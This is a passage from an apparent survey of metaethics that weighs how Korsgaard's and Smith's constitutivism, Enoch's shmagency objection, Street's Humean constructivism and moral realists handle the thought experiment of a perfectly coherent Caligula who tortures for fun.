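- The democratic person gives each desire its turn. Korsgaard's example is Jeremy, a student who sits down to revise for an exam, goes out for some air, stops at a bookshop, lets a friend take him to a bar, and goes home with a headache before his beer arrives.
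- The tyrannical person is the slave of a single erotic desire, which makes the rest of his soul serve it.

Plato's tyrant is wretched. He spends all his money and robs his parents, and once he has power he has no friends and is afraid to travel. This description may fit some real tyrants, but it poorly fits the ideally coherent Caligula, who looks after his money and his guards.

### Why action needs unity

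Korsgaard takes from Plato the idea that a bad soul lacks unity. If a Spartan attacks an Athenian, Sparta hasn't gone to war unless the attack came about through Sparta's own procedures. In the same way, she thinks, a movement is a person's action only if it comes from the person as a whole and not from some force at work in him. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To act is to make yourself the cause of something. If your desires simply fight it out, you are a spectator.
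2. So you must choose between your desires on some principle that you identify with.
3. The principle must be universal. It has to cover every relevantly similar case, though you can revise it when you meet a case you hadn't foreseen. Someone who made up a rule for each occasion and then threw it away would be "a mere heap, of unrelated impulses".
4. Some principles hold a person together better than others. Honour, prudence and whim do so only while circumstances are kind.
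5. Only a principle on which all rational beings could act together does so completely, and that is the moral law.

Cummiskey (2011), in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, stresses that the fifth step goes beyond the third. Other people enter the argument only at the fifth step, because the moral law requires reasons that everyone can share.

If action requires a good principle, it seems that nobody could act badly. Korsgaard replies that a bad action is still an action, just as a bad house is still a house, because it meets the standard well enough to count as one. She imagines Harriet, who has a normal mind and all the rights of a citizen but asks her friend Emma what to do before every important decision. Harriet governs herself, since nobody forces her to ask, but she governs herself badly.

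### A disciplined sadist

A Caligula who plans a year of torture, and keeps to the plan even when he gets bored, is a good test of this argument. Suppose he makes the plan on 1 January, records each victim in a ledger, and reads through it in December without regret.

The sadist passes the first three steps easily. He has a principle, he identifies with it, and he applies it to every case. He seems to pass the fourth as well. Korsgaard says that a truly just person would still be herself on the rack, whereas people who live by honour, prudence or whim lose their unity as agents under some kind of pressure. But the sadist could also keep his principle on the rack.

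Korsgaard acknowledges the difficulty in a note to the 1999 essay. Plato thought of tyranny as a kind of madness, and she compares the tyrant to a psychotic with a delusion, who can organise everything else around his obsession but loses his grip on the world. She says the trouble with the tyrant is this loss, not that his unity depends on circumstances. She calls this only a sketch and says her argument needs a fuller treatment of the case. The comparison doesn't fit the sadist, who is fully informed and doesn't make the mistakes in the ledger that a man who had lost his grip on the world would make.

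*Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of Korsgaard's book, traces the problem to the word "unity". In a thin sense, a person has unity if he has any principle that settles what counts as his decision. The sadist has unity in this sense, but so does Jeremy, whose principle is to follow his strongest desire. Korsgaard needs a richer sense in which some principles unify a person more than others, and the notice finds no such sense that ranks the souls in her order. If Jeremy's fault is that he isn't committed to any particular goal, the tyrant should rank very high, since he lets nothing distract him, yet Korsgaard ranks him last. Jeremy's fault might instead be that he gets nothing done, but a just person with an exam to pass, a rare book to buy for his father and a love interest waiting in the bar could also fail at all three and end up with a headache.

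Korsgaard also argues from unity over time. Parfit described a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who will one day inherit land. He expects to grow conservative, so he signs a contract now to give the land to the peasants and makes his wife promise never to release him from it. Korsgaard thinks he is at war with himself, because he treats his later self's reasons as obstacles rather than reasons. To be a single agent over time, he must let the reasons of one of his selves have authority for another. She concludes that reasons have to be public, and that public reasons also have authority between people.

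The sadist shares reasons with his later self, since in November he is still carrying out the resolution he made in January. The critical notice explains why this needn't commit him to sharing reasons with his prisoners. Its example is a different nobleman, who believes that each nobleman should give his land to his own serfs. This is a private reason in Korsgaard's sense, because it doesn't give anyone else a reason to help his serfs. But it applies to him at every age, so he can judge that his older self would be irrational to keep the land. The sadist can likewise hold himself to his resolutions all his life without thinking that anyone else's plans have a claim on him.

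Chappell (2010), a different Chappell from the one who wrote about Tuesdays, gives Korsgaard some support in a review of *Self-Constitution*, suggesting that highly effective people who are also deeply wicked are rare. Milton's Satan and the Godfather are formidable, but they are fictional. Hitler, at least in his later years, got up at ten, ranted at his generals and slept through the afternoon, while Himmler spent as much time as he could designing uniforms. Chappell may be right that such people are rare, but that doesn't answer a critic who stipulates that an imaginary villain is efficient.

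Chappell also doubts that unity and morality always go together. When Gauguin left his family to paint in Tahiti, he may have become more fully himself by doing something wrong. The Mafioso, whose code unifies his life, raises the same doubt. Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, concludes that Korsgaard can't account for evil people, and that anyone who wants to keep self-constitution at the centre of agency must give up what Korsgaard takes from Plato and Kant.

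### Smith's ideal agent

Philosophers call Korsgaard a constitutivist because she derives reasons from what it is to be an agent. Michael Smith is also a constitutivist, but he looks for the fault in the sadist's desires rather than in how unified the sadist is as an agent.

*A constitutivist theory of reasons* (Smith 2013) begins with Hume's view that reason can criticise our beliefs and our choice of means, but not our final desires, the things we want for their own sake. Smith imagines a man who tortures a baby just for fun, knows exactly what he is doing and wants nothing else as much. On Hume's view, this man may have made no mistake, and leaving the baby alone might even be irrational. Smith hopes to find what he calls the holy grail of moral philosophy, an argument showing that each of us would choose to act morally if we responded rationally to our circumstances.

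In outline, his argument is this:

1. An agent has a function, much as a clock does. Its function is to find out what the world is like and to satisfy its desires there.
2. An ideal agent does both as well as possible, whatever else it happens to want.
3. The two tasks can conflict. An emperor who wanted to believe that his people loved him could satisfy that desire by ignoring the evidence. So an ideal agent must also want not to interfere with his own reasoning.
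4. Reasoning takes time, and an agent relies on his later self to finish what he starts. So he must want his later self to have rational capacities and to be free to use them.
5. He stands in much the same relation to other people. So he must want to help them to have rational capacities, and not to interfere when they use them.

Smith then says that a person's reasons for action depend on what his ideal counterpart would want. Torture interferes with a victim's reasoning about as thoroughly as anything can, so Caligula has a reason to stop.

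This argument is compatible with Caligula being perfectly coherent. The critics stipulated only that his desires fit together, so he could still lack the two desires Smith cares about, which an ideal agent would have.

Caligula might question the third step. If he has no wish to deceive himself, he can reason well without an extra desire to protect his reasoning. Smith can answer that Caligula would then be reasoning well by luck, since he would have reasoned badly if he had wanted something else, and that an ideal agent shouldn't depend on luck.

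The argument brings in other people at the fifth step, and Caligula has a better reply there. If he starts working out how much charcoal he needs in the evening and finishes in the morning, he needs his later self to be able to reason well. He doesn't need the prisoner to finish the calculation. He does rely on his quartermaster, and so has reason to keep the man sober and well informed, but this gives him an interest only in the capacities of people who are useful to him. He also needs other people not to interfere with his reasoning, but he can have that while interfering with theirs.

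Smith could say that it is arbitrary to care about rational capacities in your own future but not in other people. That would be true if the fourth step had shown that these capacities matter wherever they are found, but it showed only that an agent needs his own.

Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, describes the outcome as a pair of moral principles. One is similar to a deontological principle (roughly, that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good), and the other to a consequentialist principle, which judges acts by how much good they do. We have to weigh the two against each other and against non-moral considerations, so even if Caligula accepted both, he could ask whether his interest in torture might outweigh them. Smith thinks the theory itself determines the weights, in which case Caligula wouldn't be free to choose them.

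### Why be an agent?

In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), David Enoch objects to constitutivism while granting, for the sake of argument, Korsgaard's claim that nobody can be an agent without aiming to constitute himself. He imagines someone who hears this claim and isn't troubled. This person says that if he doesn't count as an agent, he is happy to be a shmagent, which is very like an agent but lacks that aim. A builder could similarly say that he doesn't mind whether his leaky building counts as a house.

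Enoch argues that the standards of an activity give you reasons only if you have a reason to take part in it. Trying to checkmate your opponent may be part of playing chess, but that doesn't matter to someone who has no reason to play. In *Constitutivism*, a later chapter on Smith, Enoch calls the constitutivist idea natural and attractive because it promises to explain reasons without mysterious facts, but he lists the shmagency objection among its problems.

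The usual reply is that agency is inescapable. Unlike a chess game, it can't be walked away from, because walking away is something an agent does. Someone who asks why he should be an agent is asking for reasons and presumably means to be guided by them, so he is already exercising the agency he claims to stand outside. J. David Velleman and Luca Ferrero have defended this reply in the most detail. In *New Shmagency Worries*, Leffler says the standard version is that the shmagent defeats himself, but he thinks newer forms of the objection survive it.

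In *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), Enoch replies that being unable to stop doing something doesn't give you a reason to care about its standards. A man who couldn't stop playing chess could still wonder why he should try to win. Enoch also thinks it doesn't matter much whether the shmagent defeats himself by stating his challenge. He compares the shmagent to a sceptic who uses reasoning to attack reasoning. The sceptic may be inconsistent, but if his argument starts from things we believe, we still have to find out what is wrong with it. Likewise, showing that the shmagent defeats himself doesn't explain why the standards of agency have authority over us.

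Ferrero thinks this revised challenge fails too. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* responds differently, arguing that it makes sense to ask for a reason to be an agent, but that this isn't a problem for constitutivists. Reasons could come from agency even if there were no further reason to be an agent.

The inescapability reply seems right about a modest kind of agency, because deliberating about whether to deliberate is itself deliberating. But Korsgaard and Smith derive morality from a much richer kind, the agency of a fully unified or ideal agent. It would take a further argument to show that this richer kind is also inescapable.

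### The shmagent and Caligula

Caligula and the shmagent have different complaints. A constitutivist who wants to derive morality from agency has to defend two claims:

- Authority: the standards of agency bind everyone who acts.
- Content: those standards include the requirements of morality.

The shmagent doubts the first claim. He may agree that a good agent would respect other people, and ask what that has to do with him. Caligula doubts the second. He is quite content to be an agent, and says that he already meets the standards, since he plans ahead, keeps his resolutions and knows what he is doing. (Street's dilemma about the word "must" is different again, since she accepts that agents have reason to take the means to their ends.)

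The inescapability reply doesn't work against Caligula, even if it works against the shmagent. The reply is that Caligula can't stop being an agent, but he never wanted to stop. If Smith's fifth step were sound, it would refute Caligula but wouldn't answer the shmagent.

Caligula could then adapt the shmagent's question and ask why he should be an ideal agent, rather than why he should be an agent at all. The inescapability reply is weaker here because hardly anyone is an ideal agent. Gibbard's Caligula would take a drug that destroyed his reason if it led to enough extra suffering, so he would hardly mind falling short of the ideal. Korsgaard would say that trying to act at all is already trying to act well, just as even a corrupt builder has to try to build a good house. The analogy is doubtful, because many builders try only to build a house that will stand until they are paid.

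## Street's Humean constructivism and what it leaves contingent

Street agrees with constitutivists that some standards bind everyone who values anything, but she thinks these standards demand so little that Caligula meets all of them. She therefore accepts that he has conclusive reason to torture people. She then has to explain how he can be right about this when most real people who act cruelly are wrong about their reasons.

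### How the test works

In "Constructivism about Reasons" (2008), Street tests a judgement about reasons by whether it withstands scrutiny from the person's other judgements about reasons. Greif explains in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (2025) that a judgement withstands this scrutiny if it follows from those other judgements, together with the facts, by the rules of valuing itself.

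A judgement of this kind is more than a desire. Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, quotes Street's example of a woman whose friend lent her a car two months ago. She sees the loan as a reason to do the friend a favour now, which is quite different from wanting a doughnut.

As with Anna and Ben, the relevant standpoint is that of the person whose reasons we are discussing. If Seneca says that Caligula has no reason to torture prisoners, Caligula's values determine whether Seneca is right.

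Greif compares the procedure with gambling, using an example from Rawls. If people make a series of fair bets, the resulting distribution of money is fair, however lopsided, because there is no separate standard for what each person should have. Street likewise has no separate list of good values that the results must match.

She illustrates the procedure with two imaginary organisms that have one conscious value each. One values its own survival and the other values its own death. What each has reason to do when it comes across a plant depends on whether the plant is poisonous:

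| | Poisonous plant | Nutritious plant |
|---|---|---|
| Organism that values survival | Reason not to eat it | Reason to eat it |
| Organism that values death | Reason to eat it | Reason not to eat it |

The organisms have these reasons even if they know nothing about plants. If the first one eats the poisonous plant because the plant looks like food, it makes a mistake by its own standards. But neither organism is mistaken in what it values, because a value can be mistaken only if the organism's other values count against it, and these organisms have no other values.

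Gibbard's Caligula, whose only policy is to maximise suffering, is in much the same position. Strictly speaking, the theory doesn't make his policy correct, because he has no other values to support it. The policy is just the standard for judging his other choices, so if hot irons hurt more than whips, he has a reason to use irons. The Caligula who tortures for fun may also value other things, such as staying in power. His love of torture survives scrutiny because the critics stipulate that none of his values conflict.

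Marcus, a schoolteacher, judges that he has conclusive reason to humiliate a pupil with a stammer because it would be funny. Unlike the coherent Caligula, he also thinks he should protect his pupils, wants them to trust him, and still despises a teacher who once humiliated him in this way. These attitudes support one another and shape much of his life, whereas the joke is an isolated impulse. His judgement about it therefore doesn't withstand scrutiny from the standpoint of his other values, and he is mistaken even if he is pleased with himself afterwards.

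Marcus's mistake isn't that he fails to see that cruelty is bad. If Caligula felt one pang of pity and judged that he had conclusive reason to release a prisoner, the same procedure would show that the pity was the mistake.

In *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, Hopster (2017) suspects that the real Caligula was mistaken by his own standards, since nothing suggests he was reflective, imaginative or well informed. That may be so, but lacking these qualities doesn't alone show that his deeper values opposed torture.

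### What every valuer shares

For Street, the only standards that hold for everyone are the rules built into valuing itself. Besides non-contradiction and the rule about means, Walden finds two more in her work. Under the first, if Caligula values torturing the man in the end cell, and that man is Titus, he values torturing Titus. Under the second, if he values making every prisoner suffer, and Titus is a prisoner, he values making Titus suffer.

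These rules are essentially the laws of elementary logic applied to valuing, and only the one about means is distinctively practical. None of them refers to pain or other people, so Caligula can follow them as easily as a compassionate person can.

Everything else depends on evolution, upbringing and circumstance. Hopster quotes some of the judgements that Street thinks a creature could in principle make, such as that plants are more valuable than human beings, or that something's being purple is a reason to scream at it. Compared with this range, human beings hardly disagree at all. We nearly all think that the heat of a fire is a reason to keep our hands out of it. Hopster puts this down to our common evolutionary history, similar institutions and a growing stock of shared knowledge. (Street also uses the influence of evolution on our values as an argument against realism.)

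### Living with contingency

In *Coming to Terms with Contingency*, Street accepts that our reasons depend on the values we happen to start with. This can make morality look arbitrary. If Marcus would have had reason to torment his pupils had he been born with Caligula's values, he might wonder why he should take his actual reasons seriously.

Street thinks Caligula can't sensibly ask whether his values are correct while setting all of them aside. To ask whether one value is correct, he has to rely on others, and if he suspends them all, nothing makes one answer better than another. He could perhaps stop valuing things altogether, but then he would have no reasons of any kind.

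As long as he cares about his pupils, it is hard to see why his caring should count for less because it is an accident. A father who knows that he would have loved a different child if he had married someone else still seems to have a reason to feed the child he has.

This is a good answer for Marcus, but Caligula can give it too. He may know that a different childhood would have made him gentle, and still go on torturing people. Street accepts this and asks us to imagine such characters more carefully. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* quotes her response to Gibbard's ideally coherent anorexic. Street suggests that we might tell this woman "Go for it" after long talks had assured us that she was consistent and had no illusions.

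Nobody would say that to Caligula, because his plans require victims. Street also remarks that an accurately imagined eccentric would look more like a visitor from another planet than a human being. That may make her verdict on Caligula less shocking. But the Mafioso is recognisably human, and if his code survives scrutiny, she has to reach the same verdict about him.

Street is still looking for something more universal. In *Constructivism in Ethics and the Problem of Attachment and Loss* (2016), she tries to find a problem that every valuer faces just by being a valuer, and hopes that an ethical outlook might solve it.

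### Does the procedure rely on hidden values?

Greif argues that Street's procedure can't give answers without taking particular values for granted, though Street claims that it doesn't take any for granted. His example is Joe, who enjoys smoking but cares more about living a long time. Joe will conclude that he should give up cigarettes if he reasons from his desire for a long life, but that he needn't live so long if he reasons from his enjoyment of smoking.

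As with Beth's chili, Street wants Joe to start from the value that is more deeply his. Greif replies that someone who ignored this rule would still be valuing something, though perhaps badly. If so, the rule is an extra assumption about how people should reason rather than part of what valuing is, and Street says she can do without such assumptions.

Her best reply is probably that the rule adds nothing to what caring more already involves. Caring more about your health consists partly in being disposed to put it first, so someone who put cigarettes first every time would show that he cared more about them. Greif objects that this would make it impossible to underestimate what you value. But Joe can still underestimate what he values on a bad evening, because one evening doesn't settle what he is disposed to do over the years.

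This reply is less helpful for complicated conflicts. Greif describes a closeted lesbian whose sexual orientation conflicts with her religion, her fear of rejection and several other commitments. Suppose her sexuality has a strength of 5 and four opposing values have a strength of 2 each. It outweighs any one of them, but their combined strength is 8. The concept of valuing doesn't seem to determine whether we should add them up. Street is willing to say that some questions about reasons have no answer, but conflicts like this are common, and people in them badly want an answer.

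Greif's objection threatens the verdict on Marcus, which depends on ranking his concern for his pupils above his joke, but not the verdict on Caligula, who has no conflicts to resolve. This is awkward for Street, because her claim about Caligula is much easier to accept if her theory also shows that ordinary cruel people are wrong.

Greif also doubts that the theory can distinguish a mistake from a change of values. If Marcus says "To hell with it" and tells the joke, perhaps he now cares less about his pupils and so isn't mistaken. But there may still be a difference, even if we often can't tell which has happened. If Marcus lies awake that night and apologises in the morning, we have good evidence that his values never changed.

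Mistakes can also change what a person has reason to do later. Suppose Marcus wrongly concludes that kindness conflicts with his other values, and gives it up. He then makes a similar error about fairness, and eventually arrives at a fully coherent set of cruel values. Each step was a mistake when he took it, but his reasons now depend on his new values, which give him reason to be cruel. Greif thinks it would be hard to take reasons seriously if they could rest on errors in this way.

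Street could point out that mistakes often affect what we should do. Someone who breaks a vase by accident, for example, should pay for it. But paying makes up for the mistake, whereas Marcus may have no reason even to want his old values back. A reader who finds this intolerable probably agrees with the realist that kindness mattered independently of Marcus's values.

A reformed villain raises the opposite difficulty. Greif imagines a former Ku Klux Klan member who was thoroughly racist, had no false beliefs about the facts, and now deeply regrets joining. If his values at the time gave him no conclusive reason to stay out, his regret seems mistaken. Hopster answers that it would be peculiar for the man to criticise his earlier self for missing a reason he could never have found. But the man presumably regrets what he did to other people, not his failure to find a reason. A better reply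 is that his present values give him reason to regret the harm and make amends, even if his earlier self had no reason to avoid causing it.

Greif's other main charge is that Street's theory is just a form of individual relativism, since each person's reasons depend on that person's values. Street may not mind the label, since one of her manuscripts, cited by Guardo, is called *How to Be a Relativist about Normativity*. But her theory avoids the kind of relativism on which people with different standards can't really disagree. If Seneca thinks Caligula has reason to stop and a courtier thinks he doesn't, they contradict each other, and one of them is right.

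But under Street's theory, we can't ask whether torturing children for fun is wrong without specifying whose standpoint we mean. Street can add that it is wrong from the standpoint of nearly anyone likely to ask. She can't give critics like Greif the answer they want, which is one that would still hold if everyone had Caligula's values.

### Soup or salad

Street's view gives Caligula more reasons than most people would like. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that it can also give other people too few. The diner in its example reaches contradictory verdicts on the soup and the salad, so he hasn't made a judgement about either. On Street's view, judgements are the source of reasons. Since the diner hasn't judged that the soup's being tasty and filling counts in its favour, he seems to have no reason to choose it, and the same goes for the salad.

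Street can't settle the matter by asking which judgement is more deeply the diner's own, because both are trivial. She might instead start from his earlier judgement that he ought to have something for lunch, but the soup isn't a necessary means to lunch, since the salad would do just as well. Extending her rule to cover sufficient means would have the strange result that anyone who ought to stop being hungry has some reason to kill themselves, since death is a sufficient means of ending hunger.

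The paper also considers an exception for means that a person judges he has no reason to take, but objects that Street allows no such exception for necessary means. On her view, if someone judges that he must get to Rome and can only get there by plane, he has a reason to board the plane even if he judges that he has none.

Street has a partial answer. To have lunch, the diner must have either the soup or the salad, so Street can derive that he has a reason to have one or the other, as the paper acknowledges. But she can't derive a reason to have the soup in particular, or a reason to have the salad in particular.

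That may be enough. The paper's objection is that it would be unreasonable to tell the diner to have nothing, but R(S ∨ L) already gives him a reason not to do that. Street still has to deny that the soup's being tasty is a reason to choose it, which is odd, but the diner doesn't need that reason to eat lunch.

### A Caligula among believers

Street has claimed that one conclusion about reasons, constructivism itself, does follow from every possible standpoint. Guardo calls this the Kantian basis of her theory and argues that it is inconsistent with her account of reasons for belief.

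Street thinks her evolutionary argument gives everyone conclusive reason to accept constructivism. Guardo points out that the argument relies on two principles about what people should believe. One is that you should think it very likely that most of your values have nothing to do with the truth if your other beliefs make this very likely. The other is that you should judge scientific hypotheses by the usual virtues, such as simplicity and explanatory power. But Street is also a constructivist about reasons for belief, so these principles apply to a person only if they follow from that person's own standards.

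Guardo then imagines Shannon, who normally follows the evidence but makes an exception for conclusions that would leave her severely depressed. Scepticism about all her values would do that, so by her own standards she has no reason to draw the sceptical conclusion, and Street's argument fails for her. Shannon is roughly like Caligula, except that her peculiar standards are for belief rather than action. Even so, it would be hard to say that she isn't really a believer.

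Guardo thinks Street should give up the Kantian basis and keep the rest. Actual realists accept the two principles, so the argument can still work on them, even if it wouldn't work on every possible realist.

Giving it up revives another worry, though. If constructivism is itself a judgement about reasons, then by its own account it is true only from some standpoints, and a realist can reply that it isn't true from theirs. Guardo answers that constructivism is a theory about how to evaluate judgements about what people should do, not one of those judgements, so it doesn't apply to itself. This seems right, and it lets Street say that Caligula has reason to torture without adding that this is true only for people who share her outlook.

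### Attempts to narrow the contingency

Some philosophers accept Street's general approach but think that it leaves less contingent than she supposes. Julia Driver argues that social beings commit themselves to certain reasons just by evaluating things. Her claim is more modest than Korsgaard's, because a creature with no social life could lack these reasons. Caligula couldn't avoid them so easily, since he depends on his guards and gives orders. But the reasons would have to protect his prisoners as well as his guards, and depending on some people doesn't obviously commit him to respecting everyone.

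Dale Dorsey has defended a perfectionist version of Humean constructivism. Perfectionists hold that what is good for a creature depends on the kind of creature it is. An appeal to human nature might rule out a human Caligula, depending on what that nature includes. It would not rule out possible agents of other kinds whose nature includes nothing that counts against torture.

Hopster keeps Street's account of reasons but changes what it means for a moral judgement to be objective. He asks how many different standpoints the judgement follows from, whereas realists ask whether it is true independently of anyone's attitudes. The more varied the standpoints, the more objective the judgement, so objectivity comes in degrees.

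He thinks this fits what psychologists have found about ordinary moral thinking. In a 2013 study by Jennifer Wright and colleagues, most participants classed the acceptability of first-trimester abortion as a moral issue, but only 15 per cent of responses treated it as an objective one. For robbing a bank to pay for a holiday, the figure was between 60 and 85 per cent. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues found in 2011 that people became more relativist as they considered more distant cultures, and then aliens. Hopster calls such people "cultural absolutists, but galactic relativists".

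So perhaps ordinary people wouldn't insist that an alien Caligula was making a mistake. Hopster admits that nobody had tested this directly. Even if a test confirmed it, people's willingness to excuse aliens wouldn't show that they would excuse the Mafioso.

Hopster also suggests that we shouldn't count fully coherent agents with very bizarre values as moral agents. This makes it easier to say that morality binds all moral agents, but only by excluding the agents it doesn't bind. A Kantian could hardly accept this as a successful reply to the Caligula objection.

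Walden questions the choice between universal features of practical reason and each person's particular values, because some influences on what we do are neither. His main example is a social schema, a set of shared concepts and habits that people absorb from their society. Schemas work rather like grammar. English grammar could have been different, but it isn't one of a speaker's aims, and she can't change it just by deciding to.

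Suppose someone insults Igor, who grew up in an honour culture. It seems obvious that, from his own point of view, Igor has a reason to challenge the man to a duel. Walden thinks Street's rules don't imply that he does. A duel isn't necessary for saving Igor's honour, because he might give a brilliant speech against duelling or find an ingenious way to humiliate the other man. But these options don't occur to Igor as serious possibilities. Walden proposes that we work out Igor's reasons by considering only the options he sees as serious possibilities, and among those the duel is the necessary means.

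In the same way, a person with a moral upbringing may never consider stealing a stranger's wallet. Walden concludes that such a person has no reason to steal it, even without any particular love of honesty. This gives morality some hold on people that doesn't depend on their individual values. Walden concedes that the hold is fragile, since a strong enough desire for cash can break it and professional burglars can train themselves out of it. He also concedes that what morality requires on this account may vary between communities.

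It won't restrain Caligula, who considers torture every morning, and it could make the Mafioso's position worse. If he grew up in the mob, letting an informer leave town may be as unthinkable to him as stealing the wallet is to other people. On Walden's view, killing the informer might then be the necessary means to keeping his honour. Even if he came to doubt the code, changing his mind about honour wouldn't be enough. Walden thinks someone in this position has to retrain how he reasons, and sometimes try to overturn the social structures that taught him to reason that way.

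## The realist argument from consistent villains

Street concludes that Caligula has conclusive reason to torture people, and robust realists think that a theory with this result must be false. Their argument is:

1. Caligula has conclusive reason not to torture people for fun.
2. Nothing in his values, even combined with full information, gives him this reason.
3. If a person's reasons depend on anyone's values, they depend on that person's own.
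4. So at least one reason holds independently of what anyone values.

Without the third premise, the argument shows only that the reason doesn't depend on Caligula's values. The reason might still depend on his victims' values, since they badly want him to stop, or on ours.

A realist can drop the third premise by changing the example. Suppose everyone shares the outlook of Gibbard's Caligula, who wants as much suffering as possible and doesn't care whose it is. Then nobody's values count against torture, so if torture is still wrong, its wrongness doesn't depend on anyone's values. Erdur (2016), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism*, describes a similar motive for realism. If right and wrong depended on our opinions, genocide and slavery would have been right had we approved of them, and many philosophers posit an independent moral reality to avoid this conclusion. But in the Caligula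 example the victims approve of their own torture, so some people will be less sure that it is wrong.

Kantians reject the second premise. Street accepts the second and third but rejects the first, so to persuade her, a realist needs support for the first that she doesn't already discount.

### Parfit and future agony

*Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* (Shemmer 2019) discusses a parallel argument by Parfit about a person's own future. The argument targets subjectivism, the view that all of a person's reasons come from his desires. Suppose you know you will be in agony later unless you act now, and you don't care.

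1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid his own future agony.
2. If reasons came only from present desires, a person who didn't care about his future agony could lack this reason.
3. So reasons don't come only from present desires.

Shemmer's own example is a young hiker who jumps from rock to rock at the edge of a cliff without a rope. At the moment, he doesn't care at all that if he falls, he may spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair, cursing his younger self.

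The subjectivist David Sobel accepts Parfit's first premise and tries to explain it with a transfer principle: if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help bring it about. The injured hiker will want his pain to stop, so he has a reason to be careful today. His reason still comes from something he will care about. Shemmer objects that the principle would justify too much. If you knew you would one day lose all your intellectual interests and live only for money, it would give you a reason to start working now towards a fortune you don't want. Street instead denies that future agony must give someone a present reason.

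Sobel's reply shows that a philosopher can accept Parfit's conclusion without becoming a realist, because future desires are still desires. But it doesn't help with Caligula, who will never be one of his prisoners and in ten years will still be glad that he tortured them. To give him a reason to stop, a transfer principle would have to carry reasons from one person to another. Korsgaard tried to establish such a principle and apparently failed.

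Caligula is therefore harder for a subjectivist to explain away than the hiker, but the first premise is less secure in his case. Calling the hiker foolish, as we would, suggests that he is ignoring a reason of his own, but calling Caligula cruel doesn't suggest this as clearly.

### Support for the first premise

The most obvious support for the premise is that it seems true. Most people would probably say at once that Caligula has reason to stop. But they might mean only that his prisoners' agony is terrible or that he is depraved, and Street can agree with both claims. It is also hard to be sure that our horror at him is evidence about his own reasons.

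In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) uses Hitler to explain what realists claim beyond the ordinary judgment that he was depraved. Everyone agrees that Hitler would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights, so in one way his depravity depended on his values. Realists add that, given the values he had, he was depraved whatever he or anyone else thinks about it. A Humean can be just as appalled by Hitler without accepting this further claim.

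In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), David Enoch defends moral realism by considering how we ought to handle disagreements. He argues that when people's mere preferences conflict, they should step back and look for an impartial solution. If two friends can't agree on whether to play tennis or see a film, they might toss a coin. But suppose Caligula wants to torture a prisoner and Seneca wants to release him. Seneca shouldn't offer to toss a coin, or to let Caligula torture the man on alternate days. Enoch concludes that moral disagreements aren't conflicts of mere preference, and that a theory which treats them that way has false moral implications.

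Enoch's argument offers a kind of independent support, since it starts from a claim about compromise, not one about Caligula's reasons. It works well against a crude theory on which disapproving of torture is like disliking tennis, but Street's theory isn't so crude. On her theory, Seneca's values can require him to give a desire to torture no weight at all, and when he refuses to compromise he is thinking about the prisoner's agony, not his own preference for releasing people. So Enoch's argument gives Seneca a reason to hold firm, but it doesn't follow that Caligula has a reason to give way.

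### Why our values might be no better than Caligula's

Street also argues against realism itself, starting from evolution. Nearly all of us think we should stay alive, look after our children before strangers and return favours. A creature that took the danger of a cliff as a reason to jump off it, and attacked its own young, would leave few descendants. Street infers that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value.

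She thinks selection worked on tendencies more basic than moral judgements. These are tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, such as a chimpanzee's tendency to help another that has groomed it. She doesn't claim that there are genes for moral judgements, but these tendencies influenced the judgements that people made once they could talk and reflect. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel that the situation often called for killing other men's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them.

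A realist has to explain how this process relates to the independent truths about value. Street thinks neither available answer works.

One answer is that there is no relation. In that case, she says, selection has pushed our values about as wind and tides push a boat bound for Bermuda. The boat might get there, but only by luck. The realist may reply that we can steer by reflecting on our values and correcting them. But reflection means testing some of our values against others, and if selection has distorted them all, the values we test with are distorted too. Caligula, for example, has reflected as carefully as anyone could, and by the realist's own account this has brought him no closer to the truth.

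The other answer is that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise the truth. Parfit suggested that it might have favoured our ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured the giraffe's long neck. Street calls this the tracking account and thinks it is poor science. On her alternative, the adaptive link account, judging that we should return favours helped our ancestors because it led them to return favours, whether or not the judgement was true. A reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface helps us in the same way. If the independent truth had been that we should harm anyone who helps us, an ancestor who discovered this and acted on it would soon have lost their friends.

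Street thinks the adaptive link account is simpler and clearer than its rival, and better explains why we make the judgements we do. It is also compatible with her own theory. If our reasons follow from our values, then selection influenced our reasons by influencing our values, so there is no coincidence to explain.

### The lottery

In later work Street compares the realist to someone who insists she has won the New York Lottery when all she knows is that she entered it. There are countless coherent systems of value, and the realist believes at most a few of them are true. Street says we should conclude that we are probably among the losers, along with Caligula and the grass-counter.

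The realist's argument assumes that Caligula's values are coherent but badly wrong. The realist therefore can't easily dismiss the possibility of other coherent but mistaken value systems, and he can't treat the coherence of his own values as a sign that they are right.

Chappell (2012), who also criticised Street's defence of indifference to future Tuesdays, questions the lottery odds in *Knowing What Matters*. We give every lottery ticket the same chance because we know that a random draw picks the winner, but no such draw decided whether pain is bad. Chappell thinks pain is overwhelmingly more likely to be bad than good, and he sees nothing incoherent in starting from that assumption.

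A short calculation shows how much depends on the starting odds. With a million coherent systems and equal odds, ours has a one-in-a-million chance of being true. But suppose someone starts out 99 per cent sure that pain is bad independently of what anyone values. Let B be this claim, and let E be the fact that evolution led us to think pain bad. If Street is right, evolution would have led us to think so whether or not B was true, so P(E | B) = P(E | ¬B). By Bayes' theorem,

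P(B | E) = P(E | B) × P(B) / P(E) = P(B) = 0.99.

The evolutionary story leaves him exactly as confident as he was, but it means he can no longer count the widespread agreement that pain is bad as further evidence for B. In a 2019 article, Hopster likewise argues that whether Street's challenge succeeds depends on which judgements we count as ones we could have made.

An alien who started out 99 per cent sure that pain is good could do the same calculation and stay just as confident. Chappell accepts this. He thinks the alien's outlook is structurally sound but wrong about pain. He also thinks it is hopeless to look for an argument that would persuade someone who doubts everything. Parfit similarly pointed out that if a despot ordered us to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about the time, we couldn't do it, but the clock might still be right.

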